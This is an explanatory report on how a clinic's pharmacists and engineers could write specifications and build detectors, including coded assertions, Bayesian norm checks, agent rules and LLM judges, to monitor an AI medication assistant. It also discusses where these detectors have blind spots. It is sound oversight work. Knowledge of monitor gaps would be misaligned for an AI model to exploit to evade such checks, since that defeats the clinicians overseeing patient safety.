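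The security experts then rejected most of the alerts as false positives, even though the alerts fitted their own definition of attacker activity. One alert was for "psping.exe", which looks like a disguised "ping.exe" but was a popular tool that Azure's own engineers used. The experts had never meant to include that tool, but their definition described only what attackers do and left out what legitimate engineers do.

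One of Siva Kumar and colleagues' two remedies was to change ordinary behaviour where it overlapped with an attack. Azure's engineers often broke the rules by giving themselves administrator rights while debugging, which made them almost indistinguishable from intruders. The team recommended enforcing the rules before adjusting the detector. The clinic would have a similar problem if its doctors tested the live assistant with alarming invented questions, and it could give them a separate copy for this.

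The other remedy was to turn the unstated knowledge into filters. A detector for logins from unusual places had a false-positive rate of 28% and flagged 280 million logins as suspicious. After the team added rules to recognise company networks, mobile networks and probable holidays, the rate fell below 0.001%. But that rate doesn't measure missed attacks. A filter that ignores foreign logins during a holiday also ignores an attacker who logs in from abroad during one, so experts should review exceptions as carefully as the rules.

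Experts can also reveal tacit knowledge in their normal work. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that learns criteria from the comments experts write on particular passages of a text. In five of six expert domains, the refined rubrics covered the important criteria of a reference rubric better than the initial ones did, and in the sixth they did no worse. On average, they also contained slightly more criteria that were excessive or inappropriate. An LLM judge gave these scores, so they are only moderately strong evidence. A detector built this way would have fewer gaps but also some extra rules that raise false alarms, unless a pharmacist removed those rules first.

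### Experts who disagree

Experts often accept the same rule but disagree about whether an answer follows it. For *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert-written rubrics for finance and law, independent experts reviewed the finished criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them. Agreeing on how to apply criteria seems to be harder. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the verdicts of 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met 34 consensus criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals.

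Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing an unusually strict or lenient one would change little. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a question lacked context or was ambiguous, but did not rise when the medicine itself was uncertain. This is encouraging for the clinic, because it can state in a rule what to assume if a patient has not given her age or her other drugs. But missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remained unexplained.

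Some disagreements between experts concern values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health, using a shared rubric with eight factors. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. Agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they explained their ratings by different but coherent approaches to their work, which emphasised safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural background. Averaging their scores would therefore give a view that none of them held.

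Experts can agree on such a sensitive subject, however. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a structured rubric to rate chatbot conversations about suicide risk, and their agreement was about 0.77. The rubric's categories included "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which may be easier to apply consistently than a five-point scale. The two studies also used different conversations and raters, so the rubric may not be the reason for the gap in agreement.

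Gren and Dobslaw found that validation often exposed conflicts between senior experts over what their organisation's policy meant. They recommend giving each area of knowledge an owner. Where there is none, their process makes the experts settle the conflict while they prepare the documents. Jafari and colleagues would rather preserve disagreement than force a consensus. That is reasonable for training a model, but a detector has to either raise an alert or not. If two pharmacists disagree about whether the assistant may suggest a sleeping pill to an 80-year-old, somebody at the clinic has to decide, and it helps to write down the reason. Otherwise, the pharmacist who was overruled may dismiss every such alert as false when she is on duty.

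### Criteria that change once experts see outputs

Experts may also come to disagree with what they wrote earlier. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine people, all of whom used LLMs in their work, write automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. The participants worked out the criteria they needed for grading the outputs by grading them.

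Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two participants first required every name the model extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require this only of most names. Another participant marked some outputs as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks, so the grades did not show that this participant had changed their mind. Shankar and colleagues concluded that people cannot fully determine their criteria before they judge outputs.

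This conclusion may be too strong for pharmacists. The participants were developers with no professional standards for the small task, which the researchers had mostly chosen for them. Szymanski and Gebreegziabher's team tested experts, five dietitians and five maths teachers, who wrote criteria before and after seeing three answers to each question. The experts wrote detailed requirements from the start, such as limits on added sugar, but seeing the answers still helped them. For example, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet only after an answer had recommended it.

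But seeing the answers also changed what the experts paid attention to. Before seeing any, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the patient follow-up questions, and none about whether the answer was easy to understand. Afterwards, they added or revised an average of 0.6 criteria about follow-up questions and 4.2 about clarity. Szymanski and colleagues also found that the criteria from experts, lay users and LLMs became more alike at this stage, because they all wrote about features of the answers in front of them. It therefore seems best to have the pharmacists write expectations first, let them add to or revise these after seeing answers, and keep both lists.

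The clinic should also be more cautious about relaxing a rule than about tightening or clarifying it. A pharmacist who has read fifty answers without a warning about alcohol may start to feel that the warning is optional. She should drop the requirement only for a medical reason, not because the assistant keeps leaving the warning out.

Later work builds the drift into the method. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that derives scoring criteria from outputs instead of asking for them in advance. Its users compare outputs with the same or different scores to find which features separate them. According to the paper, discovering criteria this way is not enough, because the resulting rules must also work together and cover every input.

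*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) measured this drift by having people rate research ideas in two waves, with some unchanged ideas included in both. If the ratings of those ideas change, the raters' standards have changed, and the researchers can correct for it. The clinic could mix twenty old answers into each grading session. Without them, it might mistake a stricter group of pharmacists for a worse assistant.

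### Checking for gaps and repeats

A review like the one for *PRBench* covers only the criteria already on the list, so 93.9% agreement does not show that the list is complete. *Rubricon* (2026) checks for missing criteria more directly by prompting language models. The models write an answer that satisfies the whole rubric, then list what the answer still lacks. They then turn the real gaps into new criteria and discard points that matter only to that answer.

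Pharmacists could review the answers themselves. Suppose an answer does not approve ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin and refers him to a pharmacist, as the clinic's rule requires. A reviewer might notice that the patient also mentioned black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and that the answer omitted advice to get help at once. Including that advice would become a new critical expectation. The check still depends on what the reviewer thinks of, so some failures will remain unforeseen.

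Expectations written by experts can also overlap. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) measured this by editing responses to pass or fail one criterion at a time and checking which other criteria changed too. The expert-written rubric was more redundant than the automatically generated ones, with some overlap in 53% of the criteria that responses passed and 29% of those they failed. At the clinic, one rule about blood thinners and another about painkillers might both forbid the same answer, so the duty pharmacist would get two alerts about one conversation. Combining the alerts into one message would be safer than deleting a rule, because the detector sometimes misses a breach of one rule but catches a breach of the other.

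## What a written specification contains

The clinic's rule on blood thinners fits in one sentence that a colleague would understand. But an engineer can't tell from it what the detector should read, and a duty pharmacist can't tell how quickly to act on an alert. A usable entry needs nine parts.

| Part | The blood-thinner entry | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Every answer the assistant gives to a patient | The detector also checks staff training sessions |
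| Condition | The patient mentions a blood thinner, or the record lists one | Ordinary advice to healthy adults sets off alerts |
| Behaviour | Must not approve the painkiller, must refer to a pharmacist | The detector has nothing to check |
| Measurement | An LLM judge reads the whole conversation and the medication list | The detector reads only the last message and misses the warfarin |
| Tolerance | None | An engineer decides how many bad answers are acceptable |
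| Severity | Urgent | The alert waits behind trivial ones |
| Response | The duty pharmacist phones the patient | The pharmacist reads the alert and closes it |
| Owner | The lead pharmacist | Nobody has the authority to correct a bad rule |
| Review date | 1 March, or earlier if guidance changes | The rule stays in force after the medical advice has changed |

A specification includes an owner and a review date because, like a model, it can go out of date. If a maximum dose is lowered and nobody updates the entry, the detector may miss answers that now recommend an overdose.

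### Tolerance and severity in existing tools

Tolerance is the amount of rule-breaking that the experts accept. It is easy to confuse with the detector's threshold, which is the score needed to raise an alarm. A clinic can have no tolerance for overdoses and still use a detector with a high threshold.

An example in Dataiku's *Tutorial* for its data-science software shows how a tolerance can change what an expert meant. A fictional company knows that customers who placed their first order before the age of 30 are "seldom" high-revenue customers. The rule has a condition (first order before 30), an expected prediction (not high revenue) and a valid ratio, which is the share of matching cases that must get that prediction. The tutorial sets this ratio to 100%, which turns "seldom" into "never", so the rule fails when the model predicts high revenue for one of 324 such customers. A ratio of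 99% would have let the model pass.

Great Expectations, an open-source library for checking tables of data, has settings for both tolerance and severity. Its rules apply to data, not to a model's behaviour, but the format would suit a table of the assistant's answers. Great Expectations' *Create an Expectation*, part of the current documentation, includes this rule about taxi journeys:

```
ExpectColumnMaxToBeBetween(
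    column="passenger_count",
    min_value=1, max_value=6, severity="warning")
```

The rule fails if the largest passenger count in the table is below one or above six. Some other rules accept a tolerance called `mostly`, the minimum share of rows that must pass. People can misread this setting. In a thread on the library's forum, *How to set expectation to have a threshold*, one person wrote that a rule with `mostly=0.6` fails if more than 60% of the values are out of range. According to the documentation, it fails if more than 40% are. If half the values were out of range, that person would expect the rule to pass, but it would fail. Writing the tolerance in words next to the number, such as "alert if more than 40 in 100 are wrong", would help.

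Great Expectations has three severity levels, critical, warning and info, and rules are critical by default. That default seems wrong for a clinic, because every entry with no severity set would interrupt the duty pharmacist. DQX, another tool for checking data, has four levels and defaults to the second highest. Great Expectations also records a rule that fails to run as critical, whatever its normal severity. The clinic should do the same, because otherwise a broken detector looks the same as a day without violations.

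Severity levels are easier to apply when their definitions refer to consequences. Google Cloud's *Severity*, which covers alerts about software services, reserves "critical" for problems that could cause significant damage or downtime and uses "warning" for problems that do no damage yet. Severity can also determine who gets the alert. In an example from Elastic's *Configure rule severity*, critical alerts go to the staff on call and low-severity ones to a review queue.

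A specification should not exist only inside one of these tools. In May 2026, Great Expectations (2026) announced that the analytics company FICO was acquiring its hosted service, which would close to the public on 1 June. The company also said that Fivetran would look after the open-source library. A clinic that kept its rules only in the hosted service would have had to move them within weeks.

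### Six entries for the clinic

The clinic and the six entries below are invented, and the numbers are only illustrative. A real clinic would probably need dozens of entries. The first table gives each entry's scope, condition and behaviour.

| Entry | Scope and condition | Required or forbidden behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum dose | Answers that recommend or approve a dose of a medicine in the clinic's dose table | Must not exceed the maximum for the patient's age and weight |
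| Chest pain | Conversations in which a patient reports chest pain now | Must begin by telling the patient to call an ambulance |
| Reworded question | 200 test questions about doses, each in five wordings, put to a copy of the assistant every night | Must give the same dose for all five wordings |
| Referral rate | All conversations in a week | Must send between 2% and 4% of patients to hospital |
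| Pregnancy unknown | Answers about medicines that can harm a pregnancy, if the patient could be pregnant and neither she nor her record says | Must state that the advice does not apply in pregnancy |
| Patient's record | Every request from the assistant to the records system | Must confirm the patient's identity first, then open only that patient's record |

The second table gives the other six parts.

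| Entry | Measurement and tolerance | Severity and response | Owner and review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum dose | Software calculates the daily total and compares it with the table. No tolerance. | Urgent. The duty pharmacist phones the patient. | Lead pharmacist, every six months |
| Chest pain | An LLM judge reads the patient's messages and the start of the answer. No tolerance. | Urgent. The duty doctor phones the patient. | Senior doctor, yearly |
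| Reworded question | Software compares the doses. No tolerance for the 20 riskiest medicines, 1% of questions for the rest. | Same day. A pharmacist decides which dose is right, and an engineer looks for the cause. | Lead pharmacist, every six months |
| Referral rate | Software counts referrals. The band is the tolerance. | Next working day. A doctor reads 50 of the week's conversations. | Senior doctor, every three months |
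| Pregnancy unknown | An LLM judge reads the conversation. No tolerance. | Same day. A pharmacist contacts the patient. | Lead pharmacist, yearly |
| Patient's record | Software compares each request with the patient's login. No tolerance. | Urgent. Software blocks the request, and the privacy officer investigates. | Privacy officer, after every change to the login system |

The entries on maximum doses, chest pain and pregnancy apply to individual answers, so the detector can check each one as it arrives. The pregnancy entry also covers what the assistant should do when information is missing.

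The entry on reworded questions checks whether the assistant's answers are consistent. Patients rarely ask the same thing in five ways, so the clinic has to ask the questions itself. If the answers are inconsistent, the clinic can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct dose. But an assistant that doubled the dose of a children's syrup in all five answers would pass the check.

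No single conversation can break the rule on the referral rate. With 70,000 conversations a week, the rule allows between 1,400 and 2,800 referrals. The lower limit matters as much as the upper one, because a sudden fall could mean that the assistant is telling people with emergencies to stay at home. A weekly count would catch a sudden rise too late, so the clinic would also want an hourly limit, perhaps 10%.

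The entry on patient records requires the assistant to confirm who the patient is before opening a record. An assistant that opens the record first breaks the rule, even if it opens the right one and the patient gets a good answer. A detector therefore needs the ordered log of actions as well as the text of the conversation.

### From a pharmacist's sentence to a check

Suppose the lead pharmacist begins the maximum-dose entry by saying, "It mustn't let anyone take too much paracetamol." The engineer asks how much is too much. She says 4 grams in 24 hours for an adult, which is eight tablets of 500 mg, but less for someone who is very thin or has liver disease. The clinic's records often lack a current weight, so they agree on 4 grams for every adult for now.

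The word "let" is harder to define. It could cover the assistant recommending an overdose, approving one that the patient suggests, or not warning a patient who says she is taking paracetamol tablets with a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol. Software can detect a dose in an answer more easily than a missing warning, so the engineer limits the rule to doses that the assistant recommends or approves.

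Then the software has to do some arithmetic. "Two tablets every four hours" contains no alarming number, but it comes to twelve tablets, or 6 grams, a day. The engineer makes the detector multiply the single dose by the number of doses that fit into a day. In a trial on old conversations, this raises alerts on many answers such as "two tablets every four hours if you need them, but no more than eight in 24 hours", which the pharmacist considers fine. The engineer adds an exception, and the rule becomes:

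```
Applies to:   answers that recommend or approve paracetamol for an adult
Daily total:  the daily maximum, if the answer states one;
              otherwise single dose x doses per day
Alert if:     daily total > 4 g
```

A detector can check this rule, but the rule is narrower than what the pharmacist said. It doesn't cover the thin patient, the cold remedy, or someone who has already taken eight tablets today and asks whether she can have two more. The exception also allows the assistant's answer to pass if it lists six times of day for taking two tablets and then contradicts itself by adding "no more than eight in 24 hours".

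The rule is still useful because it would catch obvious overdoses with little effort. But the pharmacist and the engineer should record its gaps in the entry and cover the dangerous ones with further rules, such as one about products that share an ingredient. The entry should also include the pharmacist's original sentence, so that the duty pharmacist can judge whether an alert is a real violation and the next engineer can see what the rule was for.

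### Assertions for language-model pipelines

Developers of LLM applications write similar checks, called assertions, which are usually small functions that return true if an output is acceptable and false if it is not. In *SPADE*, Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for assertions in the history of a developer's prompt, the standing instructions to the model. Developers often add an instruction after they see a bad output, so each change suggests something they expect. In the paper's example, a prompt for film recommendations first tells the model to be concise, and a later version adds a limit of 100 words.

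SPADE uses GPT-4 to turn each prompt change into one or more functions. From an instruction to be "concise", it could produce one function that allows at most three sentences, another that allows at most 25 words, and a third that asks an LLM whether the response is concise. A response of two long sentences could pass the first and fail the second. Some functions did not test the instruction they were written for. For an instruction to avoid unrelated ideas, GPT-4 wrote code that searched the response for phrases such as "unrelated", which a rambling answer would rarely contain.

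Shankar and colleagues tested the method on nine applications, with about 75 labelled outputs for each. As a baseline, they kept every assertion that on its own failed no more than 25% of the good outputs. In an application that suggested outfits, 67 assertions met this standard, but together they flagged 88% of the good outputs, because an output had to pass all of them. The false-positive rate of a set of assertions can be as high as the sum of their individual rates. At the clinic, 40 rules that each flagged 0.5% of acceptable conversations could together flag up to 20%.

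SPADE avoids this by choosing assertions as a set, with a limit on how many good outputs the set may flag. Across the nine applications, the average share of good outputs flagged fell from about 32% to 10%, while the average share of bad outputs caught fell from nearly 100% to 93%. The trade-off was much worse for the outfit application, where the chosen set caught 62% of bad outputs instead of 97% and still flagged 22% of the good ones. The researchers measured these rates on the same examples they had used to choose the assertions, so the results would probably be worse on new outputs.

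In *PROMPTEVALS*, Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025) collected 2,087 prompts that developers had shared publicly and used GPT-4o to write 12,623 criteria for them, about six per prompt. They illustrate good and bad criteria with examples, including a prompt that tells the model to list up to five highlights from a financial table in a professional tone. They approve of limiting the list to five, because that criterion comes from the prompt and is easy to measure. They reject "specific and not overly broad" as vague, and correct spelling as not particular to the task. But they accept "professional tone" because the prompt asks for it, even though it is about as hard to measure as specificity.

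This standard suits checking whether a model follows its instructions, but it would be too narrow for the clinic. If the engineer who wrote the assistant's prompt never thought of blood thinners, no criterion drawn from the prompt would cover them. Some entries can be drafted quickly from prompts, but the pharmacists would have to supply the rest.

GPT-4o's first lists also left out requirements that were in the prompts, with an average of 1.35 missing criteria per prompt in a sample that the researchers read. After GPT-4o had added missing criteria and removed poor ones, human reviewers wanted to add fewer than 0.02 per prompt. Vir and colleagues then trained two small models on the refined lists. Both scored about 0.82 for how closely their criteria matched the refined ones in meaning, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4o in a single step. This score doesn't measure how many bad outputs the criteria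 would catch.

### Rules for agents that act

Assertions on text come too late for an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as transferring money or deleting files. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a rule language that steps in before an action happens. This is their rule for an assistant with access to a bank account:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
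enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a planned transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", so the check is true if the recipient is not a family member, and the software then pauses the agent and asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or make the agent's LLM reconsider the plan. The clinic's entry on patient records would need only a different trigger, a check on whose record it is, and "stop" as the action. The check describes when to intervene, whereas a Great Expectations rule describes acceptable data, so anyone who copies rules between the two formats has to reverse the condition.

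With handwritten rules, a robot agent carried out none of the dangerous instructions in ten categories of hazard. Without the rules, it completed up to 79% of them, depending on the category. The rules also lowered its success on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. In a test of an agent that writes and runs code, the rules flagged 333 programs. Wang and colleagues read them and judged 58, about one in six, to be harmless. Every instruction in that test was meant to be risky, so the share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary work.

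They also had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write the rules. Those rules stopped 87% of the risky code and prevented lawbreaking in five of eight driving scenarios, while handwritten rules prevented it in all eight. For the robot, the paper reports 95.56% as both the precision (the share of flagged cases that were risky) and the share of risky cases stopped. But it gives the recall, which is also the share of risky cases caught, as 70.96%, so it is unclear how many hazards the rules missed.

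Some of o1's rules were too broad and others were too narrow. Given the vague requirement "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", it banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. The researchers' own rule stopped the robot only if the target was not on a list of things that may get wet. Among the narrow rules, some protected only the system files named in o1's examples, and one applied a speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane. An LLM can draft entries for the clinic, but a pharmacist should test each draft on answers that are clearly acceptable and some that clearly aren't.

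### A monitoring language for data scientists

Rules about rates need a schedule and a store of past data, which data scientists often can't build alone. Kourouklidis, Kolovos and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Specific Language for Monitoring ML Model Performance*, created a system called Panoptes to separate the two jobs. Data scientists write what to monitor, and software engineers build the components that fetch the data, run the tests and send the messages. The clinic's referral entry might look like this:

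```
BaseAlgorithmExecution weeklyReferrals {
    algorithm rateWithinBand
    live data referred
    historical data referred
    parameter values low = 0.02, high = 0.04
    actions 1->emailDoctor }
```

A data scientist would write "rateWithinBand" as a short Python function that returns 0 if the rate is inside the band and 1 if it is outside. The last line links a result of 1 to an email. A function can also return higher numbers for more serious problems, each with its own action. A separate trigger sets how often the test runs, for example once a day or after every 100 predictions.

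Ten data scientists at British Telecom tried the language on a simulated call centre. After about an hour with the documentation, they answered most of the 15 comprehension questions correctly, and most of them then added a check for customers becoming less patient. They expected Panoptes to save more effort on scheduling than on writing new tests. Kourouklidis and colleagues had not yet tried it in live use. Because the participants were data scientists, the result is weak evidence on whether a pharmacist could write such an entry. A pharmacist would probably do better with a form with a field for each of the nine parts, which an engineer would then turn into code.

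### Precise rules and broad rules

A precise rule such as "no more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours" gives the same result whoever applies it, but it covers only what its writers included. A broad rule such as "don't let anyone take too much" also covers a patient who is taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol, or one who is too thin for the usual limit. However, two pharmacists, or the same LLM judge on two days, may apply the broad rule differently. More precise rules can fill the gaps, but each one needs regular reviews and someone responsible for it.

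Whether a precise rule or a broad condition works better depends on the kind of behaviour. Precise rules suit doses and record numbers, because these are definite quantities. A broad condition with examples would work better for chest pain, because patients describe it in too many ways to list. The examples would show what counts, such as a patient writing that an elephant is sitting on him or that he has a tight chest and a sore arm, and what doesn't, such as a question about heartburn tablets for next week's holiday.

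The clinic can also use both for the same harm. The 4-gram rule would send urgent alerts, and an LLM judge would apply the pharmacist's original sentence and queue its findings for review later that day. If the judge found a real overdose that the 4-gram rule had missed, the pharmacist and the engineer could write a new precise rule for it.

Before the clinic uses a broad rule to trigger urgent alerts, it should test whether people agree on what the rule means. Three pharmacists could separately apply it to the same 30 past answers, including some difficult ones. If they disagree about eight of the answers, a better detector won't help, because the pharmacists have not yet decided what counts as a violation.

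## How a detector checks behaviour against the specification

Even when the pharmacists agree on what counts as a violation, a program has to reach the same verdicts on 10,000 conversations a day. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into two parts. Instrumentation turns the system's behaviour into a measurement, and a monitor compares that measurement with a criterion and returns a verdict. For the clinic's rule on paracetamol, the instrumentation finds the dose in the answer and works out the daily total, and the monitor checks whether the total is above 4 grams.

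Either the instrumentation or the comparison can cause a false alarm. If the software misreads "500 mg" as "5000 mg", the comparison is correct but the alert is false. Instrumentation is often harder, because engineers usually can't measure a requirement such as accuracy directly while a model is running. They use a stand-in instead, such as how far the inputs have moved from the training data.

There are three main families of detector: coded checks, probabilistic models of what experts accept, and LLM judges.

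### Coded checks

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes a forerunner of the assertions that developers now write for LLMs, used with models that recognised objects, faces and heart rhythms. Each assertion is a function that takes the recent inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score, with 0 meaning it found no problem.

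One assertion for self-driving cars compares the objects found by a camera with those found by lidar, a laser sensor. Its score is the number of lidar objects that overlap with nothing the camera found. Developers do not have to calibrate these scores, so a 3 from one assertion may be far more serious than a 3 from another. At the clinic, the scores could rank the alerts from a single rule, but one threshold would not work for all the rules.

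Many assertions check whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. The developer writes one function that returns an identifier for each output and another that returns the attributes that should stay the same for that identifier. For television news, the identifier could be a presenter's name and the attribute the presenter's hair colour. The software then raises an alert if a presenter's hair changes from brown to blond within a scene. The developer can also set a time, T, within which the software allows only one change by default. If T is one second, a car can drive into the picture without raising an alert, but a car that appears, vanishes and reappears within a second raises one.

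Kang and colleagues used the same method for a model that detects atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat, in recordings of the heart's electrical activity. European cardiology guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses the condition. Medical researchers therefore advised that the model's classification should not change and then change back within 30 seconds. The assertion raises an alert if the model reports a normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation ten seconds later, and a normal rhythm again after another ten, but not if the classification changes once and stays changed. The main code for this check took 23 lines.

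The clinic's nightly test with reworded questions is also a consistency check. To check real conversations in the same way, the clinic could use the medicine and the patient's age and weight as the identifier, and the maximum daily dose as the attribute. Without age and weight, correct doses for children would appear to contradict correct doses for adults.

For each of six assertions, Kang and colleagues checked 50 random alerts by hand and found that 88% to 100% pointed to a real error in the model's output. The heart-rhythm rule was right all 50 times, though a sample of that size can't rule out a false alarm rate of about 6%. The rule about objects that come and go too quickly was right 88% of the time. Its false alarms came from the instrumentation, which matched cars between video frames and sometimes confused two of them.

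These figures are impressive, but they measure only positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. Kang and colleagues did not check a sample of outputs without alerts, so the study does not show how many of the models' errors the assertions missed. They may have missed many. The heart-rhythm model was only about 71% accurate, and a recording to which it gave the same wrong label throughout would never break the 30-second rule. Retraining the model on corrections suggested by the rule raised its accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, which is consistent with most of its errors being of other kinds.

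The models in the study made many mistakes, and the television footage came from segments already known to be problematic. If the same rules were applied to a model that rarely fails, a smaller share of their alerts would probably be correct.

The assertions in the study also caught errors that the video model had made with high confidence. Among the ten most confident errors that each assertion caught, some ranked around the 94th percentile of the model's confidence. A detector that flagged only uncertain outputs would have missed them. This matters in the clinic because an assistant can state a wrong dose as confidently as a right one. However, Kang and colleagues showed such high-confidence errors only for video, and they did not test whether assertions run fast enough for systems that must react immediately.

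### Probabilistic norms

Some expectations depend on several facts and allow exceptions, which makes them awkward to write as code. *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems* (Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, 2023) proposes expressing them as a Bayesian network. Experts choose the variables, such as symptoms, context and recommendation, draw arrows to show which depend on which, and supply the probabilities. The network can then calculate how probable any recommendation should be for a given patient.

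Suppose the clinic also has a triage tool that reads a patient's symptoms and picks one of four next steps: home care, pharmacist, doctor or hospital. The tool has no data on whether the patient is having chemotherapy, but the doctors' network includes this information. Under the clinic's protocol, which is invented for this example, nearly all chemotherapy patients should see a doctor, even for minor complaints.

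To compare a recommendation with the network, Onnes and colleagues began with an existing measure of conflict. It compares how probable several observations would be if they were unrelated with how probable the network says they are together. This measure also reacts to symptoms that rarely occur together, but the tool didn't choose the symptoms. They therefore subtracted the conflict among the inputs, which leaves

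IOconfl(o, i) = log [ Pr(o) × Pr(i) / Pr(o and i) ].

Here o is the tool's output, i is its input, and every probability comes from the experts' network for the current context. The formula simplifies to log [ Pr(o) / Pr(o given i) ]. Its value is positive when the symptoms make the recommendation less probable and negative when they make it more probable.

Suppose a chemotherapy patient has a sore throat but no fever, and the tool recommends home care. In the network, the probability of home care for chemotherapy patients in general is 0.02. Of these patients, 10% report this symptom, and 0.6% both report it and should get home care. Using natural logarithms, IOconfl is log(0.02 × 0.10 / 0.006), or about −1.10. The table compares this with the case where the tool recommends a doctor.

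| Recommendation | Probability before the symptom | Probability after the symptom | IOconfl | Alert if above 0? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home care | 0.02 | 0.06 | −1.10 | No |
| Doctor | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.13 | Yes |

A threshold of 0 gets both cases wrong. The sore throat has tripled the probability of home care, so there is no alert, although home care is still a poor choice. It has slightly lowered the probability of a doctor's appointment, so there is an alert, although a doctor is still by far the best choice. This is why Onnes and colleagues reject a fixed threshold of 0 in their later paper. That threshold flags recommendations that have become less probable, but the clinic wants to find those that are unacceptable for this patient.

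They replace it with a threshold that depends on the output and the context:

τ = log(r × Pr(o)),

where r is the number of possible outputs. With four possible next steps, the threshold is log(4 × 0.02), or −2.53, for home care and log(4 × 0.80), or 1.16, for a doctor. Home care now raises an alert, because −1.10 is above −2.53, and the doctor's appointment does not.

Pr(o) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the new rule raises an alert when Pr(o given i) is below 1/r. For example, a tool that picks the most probable of four options must give that option a probability of at least 25%. If the experts' network gives it less than 25%, some other option is more probable according to the experts.

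This makes the rule simple, but the limit then depends on how many options the tool has. If the clinic divided its four next steps into 20 finer ones, the limit would fall to 5%, and home care at 6% would no longer raise an alert. With four options, an acceptable second choice with a probability of 20% would raise an alert. The doctors would also have to agree on what a probability of 6% means. It could mean that home care is right for six in 100 such patients, or that six in 100 doctors would recommend it.

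Onnes and colleagues tested the method with a network for diagnosing heart disease in babies from information given over the phone. Specialists at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London had helped to build it. The researchers simulated an AI system by removing some of the network's variables, including the baby's age and whether it had lacked oxygen at birth. They then ran 40 combinations of symptoms in each of six contexts, for a total of 240 cases. The original conflict measure flagged 28 cases, IOconfl with a threshold of 0 flagged 12, and with the new threshold it flagged five. Only one case was flagged by all three methods.

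One of the five alerts shows how context can matter. The new threshold flagged the simulated system's diagnosis of Fallot, a heart defect, only for babies in the youngest age group who had lacked oxygen at birth. The original measure flagged it in all six contexts, and IOconfl with a threshold of 0 flagged it in none. But nobody knew which diagnoses were wrong, so the drop from 28 alerts to five may reflect fewer false alarms, more missed errors, or both. Onnes and colleagues also leave open how to get such networks from experts, which would be a lot of work for the clinic's doctors.

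Before a network could check the medication assistant's free-text answers, other software would have to sort each one into a category such as "approves the painkiller", and that software could misclassify some of them.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge can read the answer and the rule in ordinary language. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a set-up in which software sends the judge the user's input, the answer, one rule and a list of permitted verdicts. For a yes-or-no rule, these are "met", "unmet" and "cannot assess". The judge returns a verdict and an explanation. The software shuffles the order of the permitted verdicts because judges can favour an option for its position in the list.

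The judge can also check all the criteria in one request, which is cheaper, but its verdict on one may then affect its verdict on another, just as a teacher may mark the spelling of a neat essay too generously. For the clinic, sending each critical expectation separately would be safer.

Agreement between judges and experts depends heavily on the task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks, such as extracting facts from records, and 0.64 to 0.79 for judging summaries and reports. For complex medical reasoning, the judges agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, which limits what a better judge could achieve.

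Judges have done even better in some recent studies. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), judges had narrow tasks, such as finding a diagnosis's position in a list. At least 95% of what they reported was correct, and they found at least 96% of what they should have, though only one clinician checked them. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a judge and trained annotators agreed on 95% of 3,864 rubric items. All the graded answers came from one model, so the judge might do worse on another model's answers.

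A judge can agree with experts on most items and still miss many violations. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, tested five judges for a project on a medical assistant for midwives in Zanzibar. Each judge decided whether AI answers to health questions met criteria written by physicians, and Ren compared the verdicts with physicians' own on 6,853 items. Where the physicians agreed with each other, they considered about 85% of the criteria met. In the table, an unmet criterion counts as a violation, and the results are sensitivity and false-positive rate.

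| Judge | Overall agreement | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "met" | 85.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 44.6% | 3.7% |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 55.3% | 7.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 67.9% | 16.0% |
| gpt-5-mini | 79.1% | 69.5% | 19.3% |
| gpt-5 | 71.8% | 81.9% | 29.9% |

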